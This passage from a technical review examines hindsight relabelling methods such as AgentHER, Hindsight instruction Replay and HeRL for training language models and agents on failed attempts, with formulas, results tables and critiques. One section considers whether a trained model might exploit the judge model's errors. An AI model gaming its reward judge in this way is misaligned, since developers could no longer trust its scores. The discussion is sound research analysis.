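Here $g$ is a reference state, $q$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables count, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If only the entries for the cube's position are 1, the set contains every state with the cube in the same position as in $g$, wherever the arm is. If all entries are 1, the set contains only $g$, and the method becomes ordinary relabelling with full states. For continuous positions, the average squared difference over the variables that count must be below a tolerance.

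During training, the algorithm draws a random $q$ for each relabelled step. In the goal input, it hides the values that don't count. Across five learning algorithms and a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised average success from 24.5% to 55.0%. Training only on the variables the benchmark uses for scoring reached 60.6%, but the resulting model can pursue only that kind of goal. In a simple maze, where the state contains almost nothing irrelevant, all three approaches scored between 47% and 48%.

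By changing $q$, the researchers could also give one trained model different kinds of goals, such as the cube's position, its rotation or the gripper's position. The model was perfect on cube position and competitive on rotation, but the cube's full pose, a stricter goal that combines the two, remained difficult.

The same idea applies to text. If a developer checks a response for ten attributes and finds six, the response meets $2^6 - 1 = 63$ different goals, one for each combination of one or more of those six attributes.

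How much a goal can teach depends on how many responses would have met it anyway. Let $p$ be the share of the model's ordinary responses to a prompt that meet goal $g$. If the model learned to meet $g$ every time and changed nothing else, it would write each response $y$ that meets the goal with probability

$$P(y \mid g) = \frac{P(y)}{p}.$$

The best goals are ones that few responses meet but that someone might plausibly want. If 99% of responses contain a comma, the goal "use a comma" makes each of them only about 1% more probable. If 10% are in verse, "write in verse" makes each of those ten times as probable. But a goal can be too specific. A description that fits only one response would train the model to reproduce that response when given a description no user will ever write.

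Leaving an attribute out of a goal should mean that the attribute doesn't matter, but relabelling can easily break this rule. Suppose half of the responses are polite and half are short, independently of each other. If the relabeller always lists everything a response achieved, only long responses get the label "be polite" on its own, because polite short ones get "be polite and short". The model then learns to write long responses when asked only for politeness. Choosing one of a response's true labels at random is better, but three quarters of the responses labelled "be polite" would still be long.

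The bias disappears if the algorithm chooses the attributes before looking at the response and keeps the pair only if the response has all of them. Half of the responses labelled "be polite" are then short, just as in the original sample. Vélez García and colleagues likewise draw $q$ without looking at the outcome. Storing a separate copy of the response for every goal it meets also solves the problem.

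### Where the new goal comes from

A simulator can report where a cube is, but it usually can't describe a failure in words. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, trained a network to write these descriptions using only the agent's own successes. When an agent succeeds at the instruction "fetch a tiny light blue ball", that instruction also correctly describes the outcome, so the network can learn from the pair. After a failure, the network predicts an instruction that fits the final state, and the episode enters the replay buffer a second time under that instruction.

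The agent had to fetch objects in a grid world with ten objects, each with a shade, size, colour and type. A deep Q-network without relabelling succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. Relabelling with perfect labels from a program raised this to about 40%, and the learned labels did nearly as well, although at most 78% of them were correct. Partial credit, a reward of 0.25 for each attribute that matched the instruction, also quickly reached about 40%.

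Cideron and colleagues also tested the labelling network on 60 combinations of attributes that were missing from its 240 training combinations. It could name some of these after seeing fewer than 1,000 examples, and the gap between its performance on familiar and new combinations shrank with more training. This shows that the network could combine words in new ways, but not that the agent could follow the resulting instructions.

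The agent tolerated wrong labels surprisingly well. In a separate test, the researchers replaced each attribute in a perfect label with a wrong one half of the time, which left only about 6% of labels entirely correct. The agent still did 80% as well as with perfect labels. I expect less tolerance with text, for two reasons. In the grid world, identifying an object took fewer than two attributes on average, so a partly wrong instruction could still point to the right object. The errors were also random, while a judge model tends to repeat the same mistakes.

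HIGhER needs successes before it can start, and Cideron and colleagues waited for 1,000 of them. From these it learns to write the kind of instruction that the agent was given, so it avoids useless goals such as "use a comma". A developer could get a similar benefit by showing a labelling model real user requests.

A pretrained language model can name goals without any earlier successes. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* converts each step of a run into text and prompts Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify which instruction the agent was following. The method counts the proposed instruction as completed if its embedding is similar enough to an embedding of what happened in a step.

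The benchmark was Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 standard tasks such as collecting wood, and the agent received no rewards from the game. It learned to complete about ten of the tasks at least some of the time, with an average success rate of 33.1% across all 22. The competing methods completed fewer than four, including one that could train on the game's true rewards. The agent also did better than the others on reworded instructions, such as "pick up logs from the ground" for "collect wood". This is only weak evidence that training on free-form descriptions helps with new wording, because the competing agents performed so poorly.

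The experiments measured success in the game but not the accuracy of the labels. Similarity between embeddings is also a poor test for many attributes of text, because it mostly reflects the topic. A rude email about somebody's manners might well have an embedding similar to that of the instruction "be polite".

### Accepting a goal only after checking it

When asked what an agent achieved, a language model will usually name something, even if the agent achieved nothing. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a new goal. The agent's observations must support every factual claim the goal implies, and two judge models must each be confident enough that the run is a successful demonstration of it.

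The method works on stored runs of agents that browse websites or call online tools. In one of Ding's examples, an agent compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. It has failed the original request but has still done a complete comparison. AgentHER relabels such a run in four steps:

1. A program or a language model classifies the failure and discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
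2. Another step lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new goal from that list. The goal has to read like a natural request, avoid mentioning the original goal and be about as complex as it. Qwen2.5-72B then checks the goal against the run, and the pair can make up to three attempts.
4. A program turns the accepted goal and the unchanged run into training data.

The complexity rule is a simple guard against trivial goals. Almost every run would achieve "Open the website", but that goal is much easier than the original request.

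Three annotators judged samples of the accepted goals without seeing the judges' scores:

| Who checked the goal | Valid on WebArena (websites) | Valid on ToolBench (online tools) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| The same model twice, with different settings | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| Two different models | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The ranking makes sense, but the differences on WebArena depend on a few labels. About 10 of 169 goals were invalid with one judge, and 4 of 137 with two different models. Requiring confidence had a clearer effect, since 15% of the accepted goals were invalid without a threshold. The threshold also discarded some good data, as annotators considered over a third of the rejected goals valid.

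The published algorithm is slightly less strict than the definition. If no attempt satisfies both judges, it can fall back on a goal that only the first judge rated valid, with somewhat lower confidence. Anyone who reuses the method for attributes that are hard to judge should probably remove this fallback.

Ding fine-tuned four models on the relabelled runs and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. Their success rates were 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 points higher on ToolBench than with training only on successful runs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate on WebArena rose from 17.8% to 26.5%. The same model reached 20.4% in a control experiment that replaced the written goals with random ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from other parts of the method or from seeing more runs, but most of it seems to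 depend on having the right goals.

Two further rounds of collecting and relabelling added only 1.4 points and then 0.3. One of the method's main attractions is its low cost, about $3 to relabel 3,000 runs. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) also adapts Hindsight Experience Replay to language agents, but through prompting.

For a single response, the condition about evidence works well when a judge can point to the relevant words, as with "names the 30-day limit". It works less well for "polite", where there may be no particular sentence to point to. It cannot establish "correct" from the response alone, because checking correctness requires a known answer or another source of facts. AgentHER's labels are highly accurate partly because web pages and tools return such facts during the run.

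### Naming every goal, and correcting for poor runs

AgentHER relabels only failures and gives each one a single new goal. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, also relabel successes and look for every goal the agent achieved along the way. Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, gives Llama-3.3-70B the complete run and a description of the possible goals. For each goal the model finds, the algorithm cuts the run off at the step where the agent achieved it and stores the steps up to that point as a separate demonstration.

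A run may be a poor demonstration of a goal that the agent reached by accident. An agent that wanders through six rooms and then puts a mug in the fridge has succeeded at "put a mug in the fridge", but most of its steps had nothing to do with the mug. The labelling model therefore marks each action as relevant or irrelevant, and training ignores the irrelevant ones. The algorithm also chooses some demonstrations more often than others, according to the weight

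$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant actions and $T$ is the total number. The fraction favours efficient runs, and the extra $n$ favours goals that need more steps. A ten-step run with eight relevant actions has a weight of 6.7, compared with 1.9 for one with four. This makes it about 3.5 times as likely to appear in a training batch, and it keeps very easy goals from taking over.

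Li and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on human-provided demonstrations and relabelled runs together. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone:

| Benchmark | Demonstrations alone | With relabelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in familiar rooms | 82.1% | 93.6% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 70.0% | 75.1% |
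| WebShop, buying products (score out of 100) | 63.8 | 67.0 |

The relabelled version reached 83.6% in new ALFWorld rooms with 800 demonstrations, more than the baseline achieved with over 3,200. Repeating the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments with three random seeds gave similar gains.

Some of the smaller experiments are more informative than the headline result. With all the demonstrations, relabelling only the final goal of failed runs, as older methods did, gave 70.2% success in new rooms. Demonstrations alone gave 78.4%, although this baseline varied by about 4 points between seeds. Li and colleagues note that a better agent fails less often and so leaves fewer runs to relabel. That explains why the method stopped improving, but not why it ended up below the baseline. With 800 demonstrations, the entire gain in familiar rooms disappeared when the agent also trained on irrelevant actions.

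The researchers checked 200 labels by hand and found 180 correct. In one of the mistakes, an agent cooled a tomato using a fridge and the model labeled the attempt "put a cool tomato in fridge", although the agent never put the tomato there. Judge models for text often make the same kind of error, as described earlier.

The labels also covered some goals much better than others. Simple "put" tasks were the most common, while "examine" tasks, which require holding an object under a lamp, made up under 5% of the labels. With 800 demonstrations, the agent succeeded at every "put" task but only about 55% of "examine" tasks. Relabelling produces more labels for whatever the agent happens to do often, and the weights only partly corrected for this.

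For text, the best idea to borrow is relabeling successful responses as well as failed ones. A response that meets all three of the prompt's constraints may also have a friendly tone that the prompt didn't request. The method for ignoring irrelevant actions transfers less well, because every sentence of a response contributes to its tone and length, whereas opening the wrong cupboard has nothing to do with a mug in the fridge.

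The size of the ALFWorld gain probably doesn't transfer either. An agent there can achieve several goals one after another in up to 40 steps, and six templates cover every goal. In WebShop, each run ends with one purchase, and the gain was about three points. A single response, like a WebShop run, has one outcome, although that outcome can have many attributes. Li and colleagues also warn that unintended goals may be worthless or harmful outside a benchmark, and suggest comparing each new goal with the user's original request.

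### Relabelling during reinforcement learning

GRPO compares several attempts at the same goal, so giving each response in a group its own new goal would make their rewards impossible to compare. AgentHER and Hindsight Supervised Learning don't need this comparison because they train mainly by imitation.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the whole group one new goal. The method trains vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. When a group's average reward is below 0.8, the algorithm picks one failed attempt at random. A vision-language model receives the video and a list of the objects in the scene, and outputs either a short instruction describing what the robot did or "Nothing". In a separate query, the model then checks every attempt in the group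 against the new instruction. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for "unsure".

Suppose a robot has to put a green container in a bowl, and all eight attempts fail. Their rewards are equal, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. In one attempt, however, the robot puts a roll of tape in the bowl, so "put the tape in the bowl" becomes the new goal. If three of the eight attempts did this, those three get a positive advantage and the other five a negative one. GRPO still trains on the original goal whenever the attempts' rewards for that goal differ.

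The robot moved in response to one instruction, but the update treats its movements as a response to another. An exact correction would multiply importance ratios over the current and all earlier steps. Each ratio compares the probability of an action under the new instruction with its probability under the original one. Such products become useless in long runs. Their median was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, and about a sixth were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step,

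$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)},$$

where $o_t$ is what the camera shows, $g$ is the original instruction and $g'$ is the new one. The median of this ratio was 0.94. It introduces some bias, because it ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier steps, but it is far less noisy. The algorithm also limits the size of the relabelled part of the objective so that a few bad labels can't dominate an update. The same problem affects text, where the product would run over every token.

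The main tests used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that combine familiar scenes with new instructions. GRPO took about 30 training steps to reach the level where it stopped improving, and the method reached the same level in about 6. These results are averages over four random seeds. The method also produced gains on two other robot models. On a physical robot, success at putting the green container in the bowl rose from 0% to 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. Each method had only one training run on the robot, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

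Several controls suggest that the improvement came from accurate goals. Random rewards, paraphrases of the original instruction and new rewards without new instructions all helped very little. Removing the "Nothing" answer, the "unsure" answer or the list of objects also reduced the gain. In a microwave-closing task, the trained robot succeeded 94% of the time, but it never succeeded when the researchers assigned the new instructions to the wrong groups during training.

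Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the labels were correct. In one of their examples, the model generated a description of a robot having poured out a wine bottle, which they present as a possible hallucination. A labelling model with 30 billion parameters achieved most of the gain achieved with a 235-billion-parameter one, so the method doesn't seem to need the best available labeller.

The robot results support an assumption behind relabelling for text, that a model can combine skills it has practised separately. Practising putting tape in a bowl and moving a green container helped the robot learn to put the container in the bowl. But a robot can do the parts of a task one after another, while a response must have all its attributes at once, and those attributes may conflict.

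The method is fairly easy to adapt because many developers already use GRPO on language models. They could pick one failed response, name something it achieved, and have a judge check the other responses in its group for the same attribute. "Nothing" would be a sensible answer for a response that achieved only trivial things. "Unsure" would be useful for tone, where raters often disagree.

But the fivefold saving matters less for text. It is a saving in robot attempts, which are slow and expensive, while a short response takes little time to write. Xu and colleagues spent about 155 seconds per training step on labelling and checking, and reserved eight large GPUs for this work. In Hindsight Supervised Learning, relabelling took 62 of the roughly 98 seconds in each training step, while collecting the runs took 12. A developer with a slow judge model might gain more by spending that time on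 extra responses.

### Trying again under the new goal

Another option is to write the new goal and have the agent attempt it from the beginning. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* as one part of a larger system. A language model rewrites the task so that a failed run would count as a solution, and the agent then attempts the rewritten task. This turns roughly half of the failures into successes. BREW uses the runs to write instructions that the agent can look up later, and doesn't train the agent's weights. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the full system raised success from 53.3% to 61.7% with one pair of models. That gain includes the effects of several other parts, so it is hard to tell how much the rewritten tasks contributed.

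A second attempt takes much less effort for text than for a robot. It also avoids the mismatch that Xu and colleagues had to correct for, because the model trains on the same prompt it responded to. The developer can then sample a normal group of responses and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The new goal still has to be hard enough that some responses miss it, or the new group won't provide a signal either.

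## Replaying failed responses under the constraints they met

If a prompt lists its requirements one by one, a developer can delete the ones that a failed response missed, leaving a goal that the response meets. This requires no labelling model. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning method based on this idea, called Hindsight instruction Replay. The method is the most direct use of hindsight relabelling on text with several attributes, and the paper was a poster at ICML 2026.

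The name is easy to confuse with others. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) had already used the same phrase for simulated robots. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* describes Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, a 2023 method that trains by imitation.

### One instruction from start to finish

The training set contains 16,969 instructions, each with a task description and at least five constraints. The average instruction has about 4.5 constraints that a program can check and 2.7 that need a judge model. In every training step, the method does the following for each instruction:

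1. The model writes six responses.
2. Programs check the constraints on length, format and keywords. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, judges the rest one at a time.
3. Each response gets the all-constraints reward, which is 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm selects two failed responses. If fewer than two failed, the model writes extra ones.
5. For each selected response, the algorithm deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and gives the new pair a reward of 1.
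6. The model trains on the six original pairs and the two replayed pairs together.

Suppose the task is to write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. The notice must be under 60 words, have exactly three sentences, include the word "kettle", contain no exclamation marks and sound friendly. The model writes these six responses:

| Response | Tokens | Constraints missed | Share met |
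|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Friendly tone | 0.8 |
| 2 | 60 | Three sentences, "kettle" | 0.6 |
| 3 | 120 | Under 60 words, three sentences, no exclamation marks | 0.4 |
| 4 | 65 | No exclamation marks | 0.8 |
| 5 | 150 | Under 60 words, three sentences, "kettle" | 0.4 |
| 6 | 50 | "Kettle", friendly tone | 0.6 |

All six get a reward of 0, so comparing responses within the group provides no signal. If the algorithm selects responses 1 and 4, it pairs response 1 with the instruction with the friendly-tone requirement removed, and response 4 with the instruction with the ban on exclamation marks removed. Both new pairs get a reward of 1. The original pairs stay in the batch with a reward of 0, as Hindsight Experience Replay keeps the original episode in its buffer.

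The new instruction is made up of parts of the original, so it always reads like a plausible request. But this also means the method can't credit a response for anything that wasn't in the original instruction.

### Which failures to replay

The algorithm replays the two failed responses with the highest score

$$F(y) = H(y) + \lambda \cdot (\text{share of constraints met}), \qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^{s},$$

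where $s$ is the number of training steps so far. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, added up over all the tokens in the response. It is high if the model had many plausible choices while writing. Zhang and colleagues call this term diversity and want it to matter most early on, when the model should explore. Later, the growing weight $\lambda$ should favour responses that came close to full success. Entropy is an imperfect measure of diversity, though, because it doesn't compare a response with the others in its group. Two nearly identical responses can both score highly.

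The share of constraints met is at most 1, so the second term is at most 2 at the start of training, while the first term has no such limit. At a branching factor of 1.2, the value mentioned earlier for assistant models, entropy is about 0.18 per token. Response 1 in the example would then have an entropy of 9.9, and response 5 would have 27. Meeting one more constraint adds only 0.4, as much as two or three extra tokens. The algorithm would therefore select responses 5 and 3, the two longest, although they met the fewest constraints.

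By step 100, $\lambda$ has grown to 263 and one constraint is worth 53 points, so the algorithm would select responses 4 and 1. With these numbers, the entire change happens between steps 52 and 63, so it is more abrupt than gradual. After that, entropy mostly just breaks ties between responses that met the same number of constraints.

The printed formula does not divide entropy by the length of the response. If the code does, the imbalance is reversed. One constraint would count for 0.4 from the first step, while the entropies of two responses might differ by 0.1, so there would be no early phase in which diversity mattered most.

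A starting weight of 2 gave the best results on all three models tested, and only very large or very small values did much worse. The exponential growth may explain this tolerance, since starting at 20 instead of 2 would make the switch happen only 47 steps earlier.

Long responses tend to miss length limits, so favouring them could also lead the algorithm, early in training, to often delete limits such as "under 60 words" and seldom replay responses that met them. If this happens, it does no visible harm, since Zhang and colleagues report that responses did not get longer during training.

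### The two contrasts

The training objective adds an average over the original pairs to an average over the replayed ones:

$$J = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} L(q, y_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} L(q'_j, y'_j).$$

$q$ is the original instruction, $q'$ is a rewritten one, and the sign of $L$ depends on the pair's advantage. In the formula as printed, each replayed pair counts three times as much as an original one, because the method divides by 2 instead of 6.

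Hindsight instruction Replay adapts REINFORCE++, which suits it better than GRPO because each replayed response has its own instruction. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises advantages over the entire training batch rather than within a group. If a tenth of the original responses in a batch succeed, adding the replays raises the share of pairs with a reward of 1 to 32.5%. Replays make up over three quarters of these successes. After normalisation, a success has an advantage of about 1.44 and a failure about −0.69.

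According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), REINFORCE++ also has a second version, which subtracts the group's average reward first. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version they adapt, but the choice matters for anyone who reimplements the method. If the two replays formed their own group in the second version, both would have a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

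The researchers argue that their objective teaches two contrasts at once. They write it as

$$\underbrace{\alpha_1\,\pi(y^w \mid q) - \beta_1\,\pi(y^l \mid q)}_{\text{between responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha_2\,\pi(y^r \mid q') - \beta_2\,\pi(y^r \mid q)}_{\text{between instructions}},$$

where $y^w$ is a successful response, $y^l$ a failed one and $y^r$ a replayed one, and the coefficients are all positive. The first contrast is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes successes more probable and failures less probable. In the second, the response stays the same and the instruction changes. Response 1 becomes more probable when nobody asks for a friendly tone and less probable when somebody does. Since the two instructions differ only in that requirement, the model gets direct evidence about what the requirement means.

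A reward equal to the fraction of constraints met does not provide this evidence. It would give responses 1 and 4 the same 0.8, although one was unfriendly and the other had an exclamation mark.

The argument convincingly describes which probabilities go up and which go down, but the proof is less rigorous than it looks. It leaves out clipping, a part of the algorithm that matters for replayed pairs. It keeps a factor of $\pi$ that the importance-sampling step should have removed, so the formula doesn't exactly match the objective. The proof also doesn't show that learning from both contrasts is faster than learning from one.

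Zhang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the model learns to tell instructions apart. In two examples, the trained model paid more attention to words that state a constraint, such as "capital letters". They also found the largest parameter changes in the value modules of the attention layers, and conclude that training changed how the model attends to its input. This finding supports their conclusion only weakly, because the query and key modules determine where attention goes, while the value modules determine what information is passed along.

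### An importance ratio that does not start at 1

A training step can include several updates on the same responses, and the model changes with each one. Algorithms in the PPO family measure this change with the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. If the ratio moves too far, clipping removes the token from the update. *iGRPO* (2026) gives the exact rule, which depends on the advantage. With the common limit of 0.2, clipping removes a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8.

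Before the first update, the current model and the sampling model are the same, so every ratio should be 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect in this case. For replayed pairs, however, Hindsight instruction Replay uses

$$\rho'_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio's numerator is computed with the rewritten instruction and its denominator with the original, so even if the model hasn't changed, the ratio differs from 1 for any token whose probability the deleted constraint affects.

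Suppose response 1 begins with the stiff word "Residents". The model gives this word a probability of 10% under the original instruction, which requires a friendly tone, and 25% under the new one, which doesn't. Its ratio starts at 2.5, already above the clipping limit of 1.2, so the word adds nothing to the replayed part of the update. Suppose the response also contains "please", with a probability of 30% under the original instruction and 15% under the new one. Its ratio starts at 0.5, so the word counts at half weight, and its probability under the new instruction can rise to 36%, or 2.4 times its starting value, before clipping applies.

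Clipping therefore still limits how far the model has moved, but for replayed pairs it also removes the tokens that the deletion made much more probable. These tokens show the difference between the two instructions most clearly. At those tokens, the second contrast loses the half that should raise the probability and keeps the half that lowers it. This may not matter much, because the model already treats the two instructions differently there and has less to learn.

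Zhang and colleagues observed that their method clips more tokens than ordinary training but still learns faster. They say it mostly clips connecting words, whereas training with the fraction-of-constraints reward clips informative ones such as "plan" and "benefits", and suggest that the remaining tokens give a more reliable signal. But they don't separate clipping caused by the new instruction from clipping caused by changes in the model. A developer could separate the two by counting the clipped tokens before the first update, when only the instruction can have caused clipping.

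There is a theoretical reason for mixing the two instructions. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) shows that an algorithm evaluating a run under a different goal should weight the run by its likelihood under the new goal divided by its likelihood under the original. Hindsight instruction Replay keeps only the factor for the current token, as Xu and colleagues did for robots. Neither version is an exact correction, because the theory assumes the new goal is fixed in advance, but here the algorithm chooses the goal because the response meets it.

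The obvious alternative is to use the rewritten instruction in both halves, so that every ratio starts at 1. *iGRPO* uses a single prompt in both halves, but its responses come from that same prompt, so it has no mismatch to correct. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the maths benchmark GSM8K, removing the importance ratio as a weight made almost no difference, while training without clipping collapsed. This suggests that the mixed ratio matters more for its effect on clipping than as a weight. However, the mismatch in those experiments came from older versions of the model rather than a changed prompt, so the comparison still needs to be run on replayed text.

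The difference between the two instructions could also be useful in itself. *RELACE* (2026) scores each action of a language agent twice with the same frozen model, once in its original context and once in a context that reveals the outcome. It uses the gap to estimate how much credit the action deserves. The ratio in Hindsight instruction Replay contains a similar comparison at the start of an update, but the algorithm uses it only as a weight and to decide when to clip.

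### Results on three small models

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which had already had assistant training. The benchmarks measure how often a response meets every constraint in its prompt. Each score is an average over five evaluations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Before training | All-constraints reward | Fraction-of-constraints reward | Replay of random responses | Full method |
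|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| CFBench | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| InfoBench | 49.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 54.6 |
| ComplexBench | 49.1 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| MulDimIF | 51.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| FollowBench | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

IFBench is the most informative of these because it tests 58 types of constraint chosen to be new to the model. The gains on MulDimIF are much larger, but some of the training data came from the same project, so that benchmark is a weaker test of generalisation.

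Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the full method beat the fraction-of-constraints reward by 3.6 points on both Llama and Qwen2.5, and by 2.4 on Qwen3. Qwen3 scored highest on every benchmark before training, so its smaller gain fits the expectation that relabelling helps most when full successes are rare. Extra sampling does not explain the advantage. The settings list eight responses per instruction for all the reinforcement learning methods, and this method's eight presumably include the two replays.

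Most of the improvement seems to come from replay itself. Replaying randomly chosen responses achieved about half of the full method's average gain over the fraction-of-constraints reward on Llama, 59% on Qwen3 and 71% on Qwen2.5. The selection score added the rest. On IFBench, it added 2.1 points for Qwen2.5, or about six of the benchmark's 294 prompts. Replay with the selection score did better than random replay in 20 of 21 comparisons, which is more reassuring than any single difference. But those comparisons involve only three pairs of trained models, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. A developer who wants a simple method could reasonably start with random replay.

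The exception is FollowBench with Qwen2.5, where random replay scored 66.2 and the full method 65.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, scored highest there at 66.7. In this experiment, GPT-5 wrote the better response in each pair. The full method beat both DPO and supervised training on GPT-5's responses in every other comparison.

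The researchers also tested whether the method damaged other abilities. On MATH-500, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects), the changes ranged from −2.4 to +2.8 points and averaged close to zero. They attribute the small gains to typical variance and see no significant drop, but the largest changes are too big to dismiss this way. Qwen3's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 69.6 to 67.2, which is about 290 fewer correct answers out of 12,032, more than the choice of questions would explain. Qwen3 therefore probably did get slightly worse, but Llama gained 2.8 points on the same benchmark, so there is no sign of consistent damage across the three models.

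### What could explain the gains

DeepSeek-V3.1 judged responses in both training and evaluation. If the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the same mistakes would raise its test scores. Other judges might well disagree with its verdicts. In *HIPO* (2026), which also used a DeepSeek model as its main judge, that judge's agreement with four others on whether responses complied with a system prompt ranged from 0.69 to 0.84.

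Exploiting the judge probably doesn't explain the main result. IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF check their constraints with programs, so there is no judge to exploit. For Qwen2.5, the full method beat the fraction-of-constraints reward by an average of 4.6 points on these three benchmarks and 2.9 points on the other four. If exploiting the judge were the main cause, the gain should be larger on the other four. The models trained with the competing rewards also learned from the same judge.

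The judge's errors can also put false claims into the rewritten instructions. Its prompt requires a plain yes or no on one constraint at a time, and the judge must answer no if it finds even a minor inaccuracy. This strictness suits replay, where a false "met" does more damage than a false "not met". But each constraint gets only one verdict, whereas Ding requires a second model to check every new goal independently and tells it not to defer to the first. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their rewritten instructions were accurate. Programs can check a high share of the constraints, which reduces the risk. At the 93.1% accuracy from the earlier example, the judge would be right about both of two constraints 87% of the time.

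It is hard to tell from the results how much attributes such as tone improved, because about 62% of the training constraints are checkable by rule and the paper doesn't report gains separately for judged ones. The benchmarks, the reward and the replay also check only whether a response meets its constraints, not whether it does the task well, unless a constraint covers this. A notice that met all five constraints but didn't mention the water would still get a reward of 1. Training on constraints alone can lower the quality of answers, as in the earlier example of the request for five numbers, and the maths and science tests would not detect this.

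Deleting constraints can also bias the attributes that a goal leaves out, as described earlier. The algorithm removes "under 60 words" only when a response is too long, so the model could learn to write long responses whenever a prompt doesn't mention length. Benchmarks can't detect this either, because they score only the constraints stated in the prompt.

The comparison with random replay changes which responses the algorithm replays, but both versions delete the constraints that each response failed. A very useful further control would delete the same number of constraints at random. It would show whether accurate instructions matter, or whether the model mainly benefits from training on more of its own responses with a positive reward. Xu and colleagues ran a similar control for robots, and Ding ran one for agents. In both cases most of the gain disappeared.

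### Telling the model what it missed

No independent group appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. The closest successor is *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper and was also a poster at ICML 2026. It trained the same three models on the same instructions, along with a set of medical questions.

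The HeRL method also starts from failed responses but keeps the original goal. The model writes seven responses, and the algorithm picks the failures that met the largest weighted share of the criteria. It then prompts the model to revise each one, given a list of the criteria that response missed. The model trains on the best revision along with the original seven responses. A failed response also gets a small bonus if its revision scores higher. For example, if a response scored 0.8 and its revision scored 1, the original response's reward would rise by 5% of the difference, to 0.81.

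In the water example, Hindsight instruction Replay would teach the model that response 1 is a good notice for someone who doesn't care about tone. HeRL would prompt the model to make the notice friendlier and train it on the result. HeRL can therefore produce full successes that were not among the first seven attempts, if the model can correct its mistakes once they are pointed out.

The paper doesn't compare the two methods directly, and their published results are mixed. For Qwen2.5, HeRL was ahead on all three rule-checked benchmarks, scoring 39.7 to 35.8 on IFBench. For the other two models, the differences ranged from 1.2 points in favour of Hindsight instruction Replay to 1.9 in favour of HeRL. These figures are uncertain. HeRL used GPT-4o mini as its judge and had extra training data, yet its paper gives exactly the same baseline scores as the earlier paper, which suggests the team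 reused them. The code page for *Experience Is the Best Teacher* also gives Qwen3's IFBench score as 37.7, while the paper gives 39.7. The lower figure would reduce HeRL's gain over the fraction-of-constraints reward from 2.8 points to 0.8.

In HeRL, the model writes a revision with the failed response and the list of missed criteria in its prompt. HeRL keeps both in the prompt during training, when computing the numerator and the denominator of the importance ratio. In an ablation, the researchers removed them and trained on the revision as a response to the plain instruction, and results became erratic. Qwen2.5 gained 0.7 points on IFBench, compared with 5.1 when both stayed in the prompt. On a writing benchmark, Qwen3 fell from 83.9 to 66.2.

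Hindsight instruction Replay also trains on a response under a different prompt from the one that produced it. The prompt changes much less, because the method deletes a constraint or two rather than an entire draft with feedback, and its benchmark results show no comparable collapse. But the two cases become more alike as the rewritten instruction gets further from the original, so a response that missed four of its five constraints is riskier to replay than one that missed a single constraint.

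## Training by imitation on truthfully labelled responses

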